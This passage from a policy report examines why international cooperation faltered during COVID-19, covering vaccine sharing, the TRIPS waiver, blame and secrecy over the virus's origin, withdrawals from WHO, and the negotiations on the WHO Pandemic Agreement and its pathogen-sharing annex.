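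Watson and colleagues also estimated how many deaths would have been prevented by meeting the official vaccination targets. If every subsidised country had vaccinated 20 percent of its eligible population by the end of the period, as COVAX intended, another 156,900 people would have survived (147,800 to 165,400). Meeting WHO's target of 40 percent in every country would have saved 599,300 (577,700 to 622,400). Both calculations add doses where countries fell short without taking any from other countries, so they don't measure the effect of sharing a limited supply.

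*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing a pool. The model held the 2021 supply fixed and divided it among 152 countries according to how many people in each remained unvaccinated. Sharing from the start of the year would have prevented 1.3 million deaths, about 13 percent of the total. Deaths would have fallen by 39 percent in low-income countries and risen by 22 percent in high-income ones. Sharing only after rich countries had vaccinated everyone over 40 would have achieved much less, because by then the virus had spread widely in poorer countries.

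Moore and colleagues conclude that distribution by need "will have beneficial effects for all", but their modelling does not support this claim. Their more favourable scenario, in which sharing lowers the world death rate from 133 to 84 per 100,000, requires rich countries to keep restrictions for longer. It also assumes that the arrival of new variants depends on the number of infections. To share vaccines, governments in rich countries would therefore have had to justify to voters either more deaths or more months of restrictions.

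The model probably overstates what sharing could have achieved in poor countries, since it assumes that these countries could deliver the doses and that 80 to 90 percent of adults would accept them. Gozzi and colleagues estimated the effects of more doses and earlier doses separately in 20 poorer countries. Vaccinating at the American rate would have prevented between 54 and 94 percent of deaths up to October 2021, depending on the country. Starting on the same day as the United States, with no additional doses, would have prevented between 6 and 50 percent. The American rate required far more vaccine than these countries had, so the first result is not an estimate of how many deaths a pool would have prevented.

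### The dispute over patents

Poorer countries also tried to increase the number of manufacturers. On 2 October 2020, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend much of TRIPS, its agreement on intellectual property, for products used against COVID-19. The proposal covered vaccines, tests and treatments, and applied to trade secrets as well as patents. Shashikant (2023), who campaigned for the proposal, writes in *Pandemic Compendium* that it eventually had 65 co-sponsors, and blames its defeat mainly on the EU, the United States, Britain and Switzerland. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but the others continued to resist.

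The WTO's TRIPS agreement already let a government license a local firm to make a patented product without the owner's consent. But Article 31(f) required the firm to produce mainly for the home market, so the licences were little help to countries without factories. In June 2022, after 20 months of talks, WTO members lifted that limit for COVID-19 vaccines for five years. The Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2022) explains that any developing country could use the decision, though members encouraged those already able to make COVID-19 vaccines to opt out. Gabriele's *What Happened to the COVID-19 Vaccine Patent Waiver?* (2022) calls the decision a partial waiver of patent rights, but *The WTO TRIPS Decision on COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022), from the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, stresses that it waived only the export limit.

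WTO members had promised to decide within six months whether to extend the waiver to tests and treatments, but they were still deadlocked in January 2024, according to the South Centre's *TRIPS Waiver Decision for Equitable Access to Medical Countermeasures in the Pandemic* (2024). No government is publicly known to have used the waiver to export a vaccine. It came too late to matter much. By then many developing countries had expired doses to dispose of, and new factories were short of orders, as *From necessity to flexibility* reports. James Love, a campaigner for access to medicines, said in IPWatchdog's *WTO Announces COVID Vaccine Waiver Deal That Virtually No One Wants* (2022) that bringing a new vaccine to market under the waiver could take two to three years even if things went well.

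It is less clear whether the full waiver would have helped if members had agreed to it in 2020. The drug industry's international federation argued that trade barriers were the main obstacle to access, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *WTO waives intellectual property rights for COVID-19 vaccines*. Moderna's experience partly supports the view that patents mattered less than campaigners claimed. In October 2020 it promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no other firm brought a copy to market in 2021. A South African company, Afrigen, made its first laboratory batches early in 2022. Supporters of the waiver can reply that firms needed Moderna's manufacturing knowledge, which it kept secret. But suspending legal protection for secrets would not have forced Moderna to teach anyone, and wealthy governments could have paid for training without a waiver.

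Even the full proposal would not have pooled control over vaccines. It would have let each government license its own manufacturers and still decide for itself what to do with the doses. Governments later discussed how to divide doses in the benefit-sharing talks for the Pandemic Agreement.

### Was it fair to put compatriots first?

National buyers took financial risks that benefited other countries. The United States committed more than $10 billion to vaccine development and manufacturing in 2020, when nobody knew which vaccines would work. Shao (2024), in *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?*, argues that rich countries ordered too much as a hedge against failure. By January 2021, five buyers had ordered enough to vaccinate their populations at least twice over, but the vaccines had a shelf life of only three to six months, so stockpiling made little sense. *"No Regrets" Purchasing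 in a pandemic* also finds that all buyers overestimated the risk of failure. On this view, there would have been fewer doses to share without national contracts.

This is a good defence of signing the contracts, but a weaker one of keeping the doses after several vaccines had succeeded, when the risk that justified the extra orders had passed. A buyer can also deprive others without stockpiling doses, because a contract for future output puts it ahead of later buyers. Governments could have agreed in advance to release their surplus as each trial succeeded. The defender's best answer is that voters might not have paid for doses they expected to lose. Moore and colleagues assume a fixed supply, so their result doesn't show whether this is right, though they suggest that sharing might have increased production by keeping rich countries short of vaccine for longer.

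Besides money, countries also contributed volunteers for vaccine trials. *Access to COVID-19 Vaccines in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries* looked at 25 countries where companies had completed trials. By September 2021, high-income hosts had received enough of the vaccines tested there to cover a median of 52 percent of people aged 15 and over, compared with 31 percent for lower-middle-income hosts and 15 percent for upper-middle-income hosts. The sample is small, but if contributing to a vaccine earns priority, the people who took the risk of testing it also have a claim.

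Some ethicists defend giving compatriots limited priority, regardless of who paid for the vaccines. They argue that a government has special duties to the people who live under its laws and depend on its protection, and that it could hardly keep their trust if it sent vaccines abroad while its own hospitals were overflowing. In 2021 a group of scholars led by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a limit to this priority. Under their proposal, a government may keep the doses it needs to bring deaths at home down to the level of a bad flu season, provided it also takes reasonable public health measures. Beyond that point, other countries' needs come first.

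The proposal would have let Britain keep its doses in January 2021, when more than 1,000 people a day were dying there. Keeping them would have been much harder to justify that June, when Britain was offering vaccines to people in their twenties and recording around ten deaths a day. Countries such as New Zealand, which had kept the virus out by closing their borders, would have had little claim to vaccines because few people were dying there. Yet their populations had almost no immunity, so they could not reopen safely without vaccines.

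Critics of any national priority argue that citizenship is an accident of birth and does not make one person's death matter more than another's, so doses should go wherever they save the most lives. Rich countries would still get more doses per person because they have more old people. When Moore and colleagues modeled giving priority to the old wherever they lived, deaths rose by 16 percent in high-income countries and fell by 30 percent in low-income ones, a smaller shift than under sharing by population. Both ethical positions would have let rich countries keep many of their early doses, but neither supports vaccinating healthy young adults there before old people and health workers elsewhere.

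## How did blame for the outbreak affect cooperation?

A government that gives away masks or vaccines has fewer left for its own people, whereas it can share a virus's genome or early case records and still have them. Yet governments also withheld information about COVID-19, and some of it was still secret at the end of 2026. One explanation is that a government has a reason to hide how an outbreak began if it expects to be blamed for it.

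### What China disclosed, and when

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat group about a SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him a few days later for spreading rumours. Wuhan's health authority announced 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December, and WHO's office in China learned of them that day. On 3 January the national health commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission, and to hand over or destroy their samples.

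Chinese laboratories may have had full genome sequences of the virus in December, but none was public until 11 January, according to *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by WHO's advisory group of outside experts. On that date Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, let an Australian colleague post a sequence online without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". Researchers abroad used the sequence within days to design tests and vaccines. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus passed between people.

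This early secrecy began before any foreign government had blamed China for the outbreak, so foreign blame cannot explain it. Local officials had more to fear from their superiors than from foreign governments. Wuhan's official case count did not rise between 5 and 16 January, while the city and provincial legislatures were holding their annual meetings. China had also concealed the SARS outbreak for months in 2002–03.

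### The accusations of 2020

Early in the outbreak, on 24 January, President Trump publicly thanked China for its "transparency". By March the virus was spreading quickly in the United States, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that American soldiers had brought it to Wuhan. A few days later Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus".

The quarrel soon blocked or delayed joint statements that would have required very little of governments. Welsh reports that G7 ministers ended a meeting on 25 March without a communiqué, after American officials demanded that it use the term "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council did not support the Secretary-General's March appeal for a worldwide ceasefire until 1 July, because China wanted the resolution to mention WHO and the United States refused.

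WHO was easy to blame because it had publicly praised China's response. Recordings obtained by the Associated Press show that in January 2020 its officials complained privately about how little data China gave them. They could not compel China to provide more, so they used praise to encourage it. On 14 April Trump suspended American funding, accusing WHO of helping China cover up the spread of the virus. He gave formal notice of withdrawal in July, but President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office in January 2021.

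Australia proposed something closer to pooled control. In April 2020 its government called for an independent international inquiry, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison suggested giving investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. The Chinese ambassador warned that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and put duties of about 80 percent on Australian barley, and over the following months it restricted wine, coal, lobsters and other goods. The timing and the ambassador's warning suggest that the call for an inquiry contributed to these restrictions, though China gave other reasons, such as faulty labels and unfairly low prices. Its barley investigation dated from 2018, and relations had been poor since Australia barred the Chinese firm Huawei from its 5G network that year.

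The World Health Assembly adopted a milder resolution that May, with China's support. The Assembly asked WHO to help find the virus's animal source but gave investigators no new right to enter a country.

### The two accounts of the origin

One account is natural spillover, in which the virus passed to people from a bat or an animal that a bat had infected. Much of the evidence concerns the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. In an early study, 55 percent of the 47 patients who fell ill before 1 January 2020 had a link to the market, compared with 8.2 percent of those who fell ill later. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two studies from 2022 in which the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and one from 2024 that found traces of the virus and of susceptible wild animals in the same part of it. Michael Worobey, who worked on these studies, estimated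 a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pattern would arise by coincidence if the virus had leaked from a laboratory.

That figure depends on how well the known cases represent all the early ones. Under an early official definition, a link to the market could help a patient qualify as a suspected case, so doctors may have missed patients elsewhere. Worobey replies that even patients with no known link to the market lived unusually close to it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and an infected person could have brought the virus in and started an outbreak there.

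The other main account is a laboratory accident, perhaps while researchers were collecting samples or working with a virus. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began. ODNI (2023), a declassified report by the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, says that some of the institute's scientists had genetically engineered coronaviruses, and that some researchers there probably did not always take adequate precautions with SARS-like viruses. Several of the institute's researchers fell ill in autumn 2019, but the agencies concluded that this supported neither account, since the symptoms fitted many diseases.

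The agencies had no indication that the institute held the virus, or a relative close enough to be its source, before the outbreak. The institute's best-known candidate, a bat virus called RaTG13, is about 96 percent genetically similar to the COVID-19 virus, and a direct ancestor would probably be more than 99 percent similar. ODNI notes that humans and chimpanzees are about 99 percent similar. The closest known relative, found in Laos, is also too distant to be the source.

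The virus has a furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells. Some people suspect that the site was engineered because none of the virus's closest known relatives has one, though other coronaviruses do. WHO's advisory group found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural evolution.

### What the inquiries found

WHO and China agreed the terms of a joint study in July 2020, but the international team did not reach Wuhan until January 2021. Its report that March rated spread through an intermediate animal host as likely to very likely and a laboratory leak as extremely unlikely. CIDRAP's *Report on COVID origins highlights clues to animal-human jump* reports that the team had trouble getting raw data and early samples. The team relied on verbal assurances about safety at the Wuhan institute and did not inspect the laboratories. Scientific American's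 *WHO Report on COVID Pandemic Origins Zeroes In on Animal Markets* quotes WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as saying he did not believe the assessment of a leak "was extensive enough". In July 2021 WHO proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused.

The advisory group that WHO then set up spent more than three years on the question. Its June 2025 report called spillover from animals the hypothesis best supported by the available data, but said it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. WHO (2025) lists what China had not shared:

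- hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients;
- details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets;
- records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

The first two items matter as much for natural spillover as for a leak. Chinese scientists collected genetic material at the Huanan market in January 2020, for example, but did not release important data from it until 2023.

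The advisory group was divided. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors, a fourth member resigned, and a Cuban author objected to the group considering a laboratory accident at all. Two months earlier, China's government had published its own account, in which it declared the work in China finished and attributed the outbreak to frozen goods from abroad. The group found no new evidence for that theory.

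American agencies also disagree about the virus's origin. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a January 2025 memo that the campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. The CIA was undecided in 2023 but favoured a research-related origin by January 2025, although press reports at the time said it had no new intelligence. The FBI's and Energy Department's confidence levels come from Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a partisan newsletter that quotes a less redacted version of the memo.

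| American body | Origin it considers more likely | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory or research accident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory or research accident | Low |
| CIA | Laboratory or research accident | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Infected animal | Low (stated in 2021) |

In American intelligence reports, low confidence means that the information is thin, doubtful or poorly corroborated. All the agencies consider both a natural origin and a laboratory leak plausible. They also agree that the virus was not a biological weapon and, according to the ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins*, that Chinese officials did not know of it before the outbreak. The White House is much more certain. Its page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the "true origins" of COVID-19.

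Germany's foreign intelligence service estimated in 2020 that the outbreak was 80 to 95 percent likely to have begun with a laboratory accident, according to German press reports from 2025. WHO asked the German and American governments for the material behind their assessments but did not receive it. Fletcher and Anderson (2025) report in *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2* that the advisory group's chair, Marietjie Venter, called the intelligence reports "very speculative". She was judging the published conclusions, since her group had not seen the evidence.

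### How blame and missing data sustain each other

Expecting blame gives a government a reason to withhold evidence. Suppose a government must decide whether to open a laboratory's records to foreign investigators without knowing what they will find. In this invented example, clean records would gain it 10 points of goodwill, proof of an accident would lose it 100, and refusing would lose it 5 because people would grow suspicious. If it thinks the chance of an accident is 10 percent, it opens the records, because it would lose only 1 point on average. If it thinks the chance is 20 percent, it refuses, because opening them would lose it 12 points on average. At a chance of about 14 percent, the average loss is the same either way.

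Heavier penalties make refusal more likely. If proof of an accident would lose the government 300 points, it refuses whenever the chance of such proof is above about 5 percent. China had some reason to expect heavy penalties. In 2021 Trump demanded that China pay $10 trillion in reparations. Missouri sued China in 2020 and won a default judgment of about $24 billion in 2025, although the award was for hoarding protective gear rather than for causing the pandemic.

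When a government refuses to open its records, the question of blame stays unresolved. In the example, even a government that was 80 percent sure of its innocence would refuse, so outsiders learn little from a refusal. China's government may know more than the one in the example, because its National Security Commission investigated the Wuhan institute in early 2020 and took blood samples from researchers. If it knew the records showed no sign of a leak, it would have more reason to open them. But they could still contain embarrassing safety lapses, and critics might say officials had altered them. Evidence of natural spillover would also embarrass China, because it had allowed the trade in live wild animals to continue after SARS. Chinese officials have promoted theories about imported frozen food and American soldiers, both of which put the source outside China.

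Politicians can keep using the question of the virus's origin at home while it remains unsettled. In April 2020 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee circulated a strategy memo advising candidates to attack China rather than defend Trump's handling of the virus. The director of national intelligence released another batch of records in June 2026, and at a hearing the next month Senator Rand Paul was still confronting Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious disease official, about the origin. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) describes a dispute in November over what remained secret. China's government has also used the question. It accuses Washington of politicising the search, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*, and has called for investigations of laboratories in other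 countries.

These accusations give a government more reason to withhold information, which invites further accusations. Some direct evidence suggests that accusations discourage disclosure. In 2021 American intelligence analysts judged that China was withholding information partly because it did not know where an investigation would lead, and partly because it resented other countries using the issue to put pressure on it. This is a rival's reading of China's motives, but it is notable because it assigns some of the responsibility to China's critics.

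Blame only partly explains why governments withheld information. The United States said it withheld intelligence from WHO mainly to protect sources and methods, and China's secrecy began before the accusations did. Blame better explains why the secrecy lasted after the virus had spread everywhere and early warning no longer mattered.

### The cost of reporting Omicron

A country can suffer for disclosing a health threat even when nobody accuses it of wrongdoing, as South Africa did in 2021. On 24 November it told WHO about a new variant that scientists there and in Botswana had detected that month. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and within days the United States, EU members and many other governments had also imposed travel restrictions, just as southern Africa's main tourist season was starting.

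Dutch officials soon found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Governments still aimed most of the early travel bans at southern Africa, where scientists had looked for variants and published what they found. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants. The loss of flights also threatened supplies of the chemicals its laboratories needed to keep sequencing the virus.

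WHO advised against blanket travel bans and warned that they could discourage countries from reporting. It could not overrule the governments that imposed them, and the International Health Regulations did not entitle South Africa to compensation. Britain removed the last countries from its list on 15 December, and the United States ended its ban on 31 December. By then Omicron was spreading widely in both countries.

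A government might defend a travel ban on a country that reports a new variant as a way to gain a few days to prepare. The ban benefits the country that imposes it but harms the country that gave the warning and others that depend on future warnings. Yet South Africa reported Omicron promptly, even after seeing other countries impose bans over an earlier variant in December 2020. Its scientists worked in universities and public laboratories that were used to publishing quickly, and its government did not stop them. Domestic institutions can therefore outweigh the harm a country expects from disclosure.

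### The withdrawals from WHO

President Trump ordered a second withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order cited WHO's "mishandling" of the pandemic, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states (Colorado Politics, *US officially leaves the World Health Organization*, 2026). When the exit took effect a year later, the American health department said that WHO had delayed declaring an emergency and had praised China despite evidence that China was suppressing information (WIBC, *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO*).

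The order also cited unequal funding, stating that China contributed nearly 90 percent less than the United States. That is roughly right for total contributions, but most of the American total was voluntary, and the two countries' compulsory dues were much closer.

WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw after a year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations for the current year. When it left, it owed more than $130 million, according to WHO figures in Telegraph India's *US completes exit from WHO, leaving behind $130 million in unpaid dues*, and the State Department refused to pay. The United States had arguably not met its own condition, but no one could force it to pay or to remain a member.

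Argentina announced in February 2025, two weeks after Trump's order, that it would leave WHO, and it treated its exit as complete in March 2026. President Javier Milei's government cited national sovereignty and blamed WHO for the long lockdown that a previous Argentine government had imposed. Its complaint had little to do with where the virus came from. Unlike the United States, Argentina had not reserved a right to leave, so its exit had a weaker legal basis.

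Argentina's dues were only about $8 million over two years. The United States had paid an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million more in voluntary contributions. After the American announcement, WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than planned, and WHO began cutting nearly a quarter of its staff. Other donors were also reducing foreign aid, so the American exit was not the only cause.

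Neither country had rejoined by late 2026. China had become the largest payer of compulsory dues, but its voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, as The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports. American officials acknowledged that they had not solved the problem of losing foreign data that could warn of a new pandemic. They planned to get such data through agreements with individual countries, and had signed health agreements with dozens. The United States also stayed out of the Pandemic Agreement. In the autumn it blocked a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026).

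### Blame or rivalry?

The United States and China were already rivals when the pandemic began. They had been fighting a trade war since 2018, and the American disease control agency had cut its staff in Beijing from about 47 to 14 in the two years before the outbreak. On 10 February 2020, while Trump was still praising China's response, his administration proposed cutting American funding for WHO by more than half. He had already announced withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement, UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council. Blame for COVID-19 gave him a reason to leave WHO that many voters would accept, but it does not explain his wider retreat from international bodies, which began earlier.

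Concealment and blame did not prevent cooperation after the SARS epidemic of 2003. China hid that outbreak too and was heavily criticized for it. Its government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, then expanded its work with American disease experts. Two years later, states agreed on the international health regulations that were in force when COVID-19 appeared. But SARS killed fewer than 800 people, and China and the United States were on better terms then, so the comparison cannot show whether their rivalry or the much larger death toll made blame more damaging in 2020.

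The United States and China signed a trade deal on 15 January 2020, and their worst accusations came two months later, when both had to explain deaths or an economic collapse to their own citizens. Rivalry alone does not explain this timing. Most likely, the pandemic gave each government a reason to blame someone else, and its rival was a convenient target. Clearer evidence of the virus's origin might have reduced the dispute, as clear evidence probably did after Chernobyl, when fallout detected abroad soon forced the Soviet Union to admit the accident. But it would not have ended the dispute, because even if the virus had been proven to come naturally from animals, China could still have been criticised for its early secrecy.

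Blame most clearly harmed cooperation that required China to open its records or the United States to keep supporting WHO. Neither blame nor US-Chinese rivalry explains most of the failures to share medical goods. Germany did not blame Italy for the virus, but it still stopped exporting masks in March 2020. Britain, the EU and the United States signed separate vaccine contracts although they were allies, and India halted vaccine exports because of infections at home.

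## What have the treaty negotiations produced, and why have they taken so long?

Governments' main attempt to prevent a repeat of these failures is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. By late 2026 no state could yet sign it, because governments were still negotiating its last part, an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), a notice of 13 November, reports that they had made progress and still aimed to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly, almost five and a half years after they decided to negotiate.

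### The missed deadlines

The EU began promoting a pandemic treaty in late 2020. IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute, calls the EU's plan very ambitious and says it touched on sensitive questions of national sovereignty. Early reactions were encouraging, and 23 states signed a letter of support. At a special session in December 2021, the World Health Assembly set up a negotiating body, open to all members, to deliver a text by May 2024.

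The negotiators missed that date. WHO published the draft they sent to the Assembly, with passages that had initial agreement marked in green and those where views were converging in yellow. Even the green passages were provisional, because the negotiators worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The Assembly extended the negotiations by up to a year.

By the final day of talks in April 2025, only the article on technology transfer remained in dispute, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), a Geneva newsletter. Some countries wanted transfers to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted stronger obligations. The negotiators settled the text on 16 April after working for more than 24 hours without a break.

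A committee of the Assembly approved the Agreement on 19 May by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Russia, Italy, Poland, Israel and Iran abstained, as did Slovakia, whose government had demanded the vote. Another 59 countries, including the United States, were absent, as WSWS's *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports. The full Assembly adopted the Agreement by consensus the next day, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025).

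Governments had reached agreement partly by postponing the hardest question. They gave a new working group until May 2026 to write the annex. In March 2026 some officials called the latest round a "waste of time", according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory's (2026) summary of a Politico report. An extra session in April did not settle the dispute. At the Assembly in May, the EU and its members said in EEAS's *WHA79* (2026) that several issues needed significant further discussion. Governments moved the deadline to May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that the November meeting made progress on both access and benefits, and that three more sessions will follow between January and March.

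If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, governments can sign and ratify the Agreement. It takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification, and only for states that have ratified it. WHO's one earlier treaty of this kind, the tobacco convention of 2003, needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months to enter into force. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029. When the Assembly adopted the Agreement, it urged governments to apply the relevant provisions voluntarily if another pandemic starts before the Agreement takes effect (WHO, 2025).

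### What the Agreement requires of states

The Agreement will bind the states that ratify it, but most of its duties are easy to satisfy. Article 4 of the adopted text, WHO (2025), requires each government to have a plan to prevent and detect outbreaks, in accordance with its national law and subject to its available resources and national circumstances. A government that spends little on its plan can therefore argue that it has complied. The articles on health systems, local production and finance contain similar qualifications.

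The wording is weakest where governments did most harm during COVID-19.

| What governments did during COVID-19 | What the Agreement asks of them |
|---|---|
| Restricted exports of medical goods | To recognise the importance of keeping such measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary |
| Ordered more vaccine than they needed | To consider setting aside part of their purchases for other countries, and to avoid unnecessarily large stockpiles (a "should", not a "shall") |
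| Kept vaccine contracts secret | To try to publish the relevant terms, in accordance with national law |
| Reserved donated doses for chosen countries | To try to donate without such conditions, where possible and appropriate |
| Paid for vaccine research with few conditions on access | To have a policy on including such conditions, with terms that each government chooses |

The wording on exports is almost the same as the G20's in 2020, which did not stop the export bans. Only the last row contains a firm duty, and each government still decides what to put in its policy.

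Other states would have few ways to enforce these duties. If two governments disagree about the Agreement, they must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means, and they go to arbitration only if both consent. The parties will set up a body to review how well each keeps its promises, but it must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations. Once a state has been a party for two years, it can leave by giving a year's notice.

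Article 22 also denies WHO's staff, including the Director-General, "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. They cannot require measures such as travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns.

The Agreement's legal form therefore places it at the fourth level of the scale, binding rules, but most of its measures belong at the second, coordinating policy. It does not provide for inspections or create a body that can overrule a government.

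### A fifth of production for WHO

Article 12 contains the main exception. In a pandemic emergency, each "participating manufacturer" would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests it makes against the disease. It would donate at least 10 percent of its output and reserve the rest of the 20 percent for WHO at affordable prices. Countries would receive these products according to risk and need. Manufacturers would take on these obligations through contracts with WHO, because a treaty between states does not bind companies directly.

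The share could be large. In late April 2021, when countries had given about a billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine, COVAX had delivered 43 million. A fifth of production would have been at least 200 million. Over the whole of 2021, manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses. If all of them had signed contracts, WHO could have distributed 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered. If companies with only a quarter of world output had signed, WHO could have distributed 550 million, less than COVAX delivered.

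A contract with WHO would also not stop a government from blocking exports. India halted vaccine exports in March 2021. If it had already signed the Agreement, the Serum Institute could have owed WHO doses that it was unable to ship. Article 12 only calls for the annex to make these products easier to manufacture and export, and governments have not accepted a ban on export restrictions.

On the scale, this arrangement is closest to a common fund, but it would pool doses instead of money. It is the only real pooling in the Agreement, because a shared body would decide who received the doses. The other four-fifths of production would still go to whoever had bought it, and the arrangement depends on an annex that does not yet exist.

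### What governments dropped from earlier proposals

The boldest proposal, which never reached the treaty, came in May 2021 from an independent panel that WHO had set up at the Assembly's request. The panel recommended that WHO investigators have access to outbreak sites in any country at short notice, which would have put states on the fifth level of the scale, inspection. States adopted neither this nor a milder version that the United States proposed in January 2022 as an amendment to the International Health Regulations. The amendment would have given a government 48 hours to accept or refuse WHO's help and required it to explain any refusal to let experts visit a site.

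The first full draft of the treaty, from February 2023, contained several commitments that were firmer than the final ones:

- Governments would have supported temporary waivers of intellectual property rights during a pandemic. In the adopted text they cooperate on temporary measures "to which they have agreed" in other organisations, such as the WTO.
- Each government would have spent at least 5 percent of its health budget on preparing for and responding to pandemics. It now has to maintain or increase its funding "as necessary", within available resources.
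- Governments would have promised a percentage of national income, with the figure left blank, to help other countries prepare. The final text has no such percentage.

The 20 percent share of production was already in that draft and survived, although it became a target.

Some of the softening came late, as in the article on technology transfer. WHO's draft for the thirteenth round of talks still used the heading "Transfer of technology and know-how". The adopted heading replaces the transfer of know-how with "cooperation on related know-how". Wherever the final text mentions transfers of technology, it adds "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. The Agreement does not require governments to force companies to teach foreign competitors, though governments can still encourage them to do so.

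Richer countries did not get everything they wanted either. They sought a separate annex with detailed duties on preventing and monitoring outbreaks, but most developing countries opposed it. Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, reports that the compromise was non-binding guidance and that the text does not guarantee poorer countries extra money for this work.

Negotiators postponed some stronger provisions, which may yet return. The March 2024 draft (WHO, 2024) defined a network of laboratories that would accept legally binding terms, including a duty to tell users of pathogen samples about benefit-sharing. It had a similar definition for databases of genetic sequences, on which the EU reserved its position in comments published by the EEAS. Neither definition is in the adopted Agreement, and both questions are now part of the dispute over the annex.

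### What the annex has to settle

The annex would create a pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system. Negotiators largely agree on how it would begin. After a laboratory finds a pathogen that might cause a pandemic, the country would identify it, assess the risk and notify WHO. Designated laboratories and databases would then make samples and the genetic sequence available, with permanent identifiers that let others trace their use. But Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that governments have not agreed whether any of these steps should be legally required. He writes for Third World Network, so his account leans towards developing countries' side.

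The main dispute is whether a company must sign a contract before it can use a sample or sequence. Most developing countries want standard contracts that oblige every user to share benefits. The African group proposes a "federated" system in which regional centres keep control of the data and manufacturers sign with WHO before they get access (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU opposes making such contracts standard and favours what it calls a "hybrid" system. According to Third World Network, a version the EU put forward at the negotiating group's fourth meeting would let manufacturers use the material without signing.

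Both sides accept the 20 percent share in principle, but they disagree about who would owe it. If companies can get the material without signing a contract, they have little commercial reason to promise a fifth of their output. Contracts with WHO would also bind companies that sign them in countries that stay outside the Agreement. An American manufacturer, for example, would be bound by its contract even though the United States has not ratified the treaty.

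Even a compulsory contract could fail if companies can get sequences anonymously. A company no longer needs a physical sample to begin work on a vaccine; researchers designed the first COVID-19 vaccines from the sequence that Zhang Yongzhen's colleague posted online. Anyone can download sequences from GenBank, the main American database, without giving a name, while GISAID, another large database, requires users to register and accept terms. If the PABS system allowed anonymous downloads, WHO could not tell which companies had used a sequence, and no one could make them pay for it. Many scientists reply that requiring a login or contract would slow research when days matter, and that no one can control sequences once they are copied to other sites. Article 12 leaves the matter open, since it requires the annex to address both "traceability measures and open access to data".

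The two demands are easier to reconcile for registration than for contracts. Registration takes minutes, and many scientists already accept it when they use GISAID. A contract that commits a company to give away part of its future production can take years to negotiate, so the system would work quickly only if companies signed before an outbreak.

Governments also disagree about when benefits should begin. WHO can declare an international emergency well before a disease becomes a pandemic. Some richer countries want access to pathogens that might cause such an emergency, but without having to promise products at that stage. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that until richer countries accept contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations to share pathogen materials".

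### What each side fears

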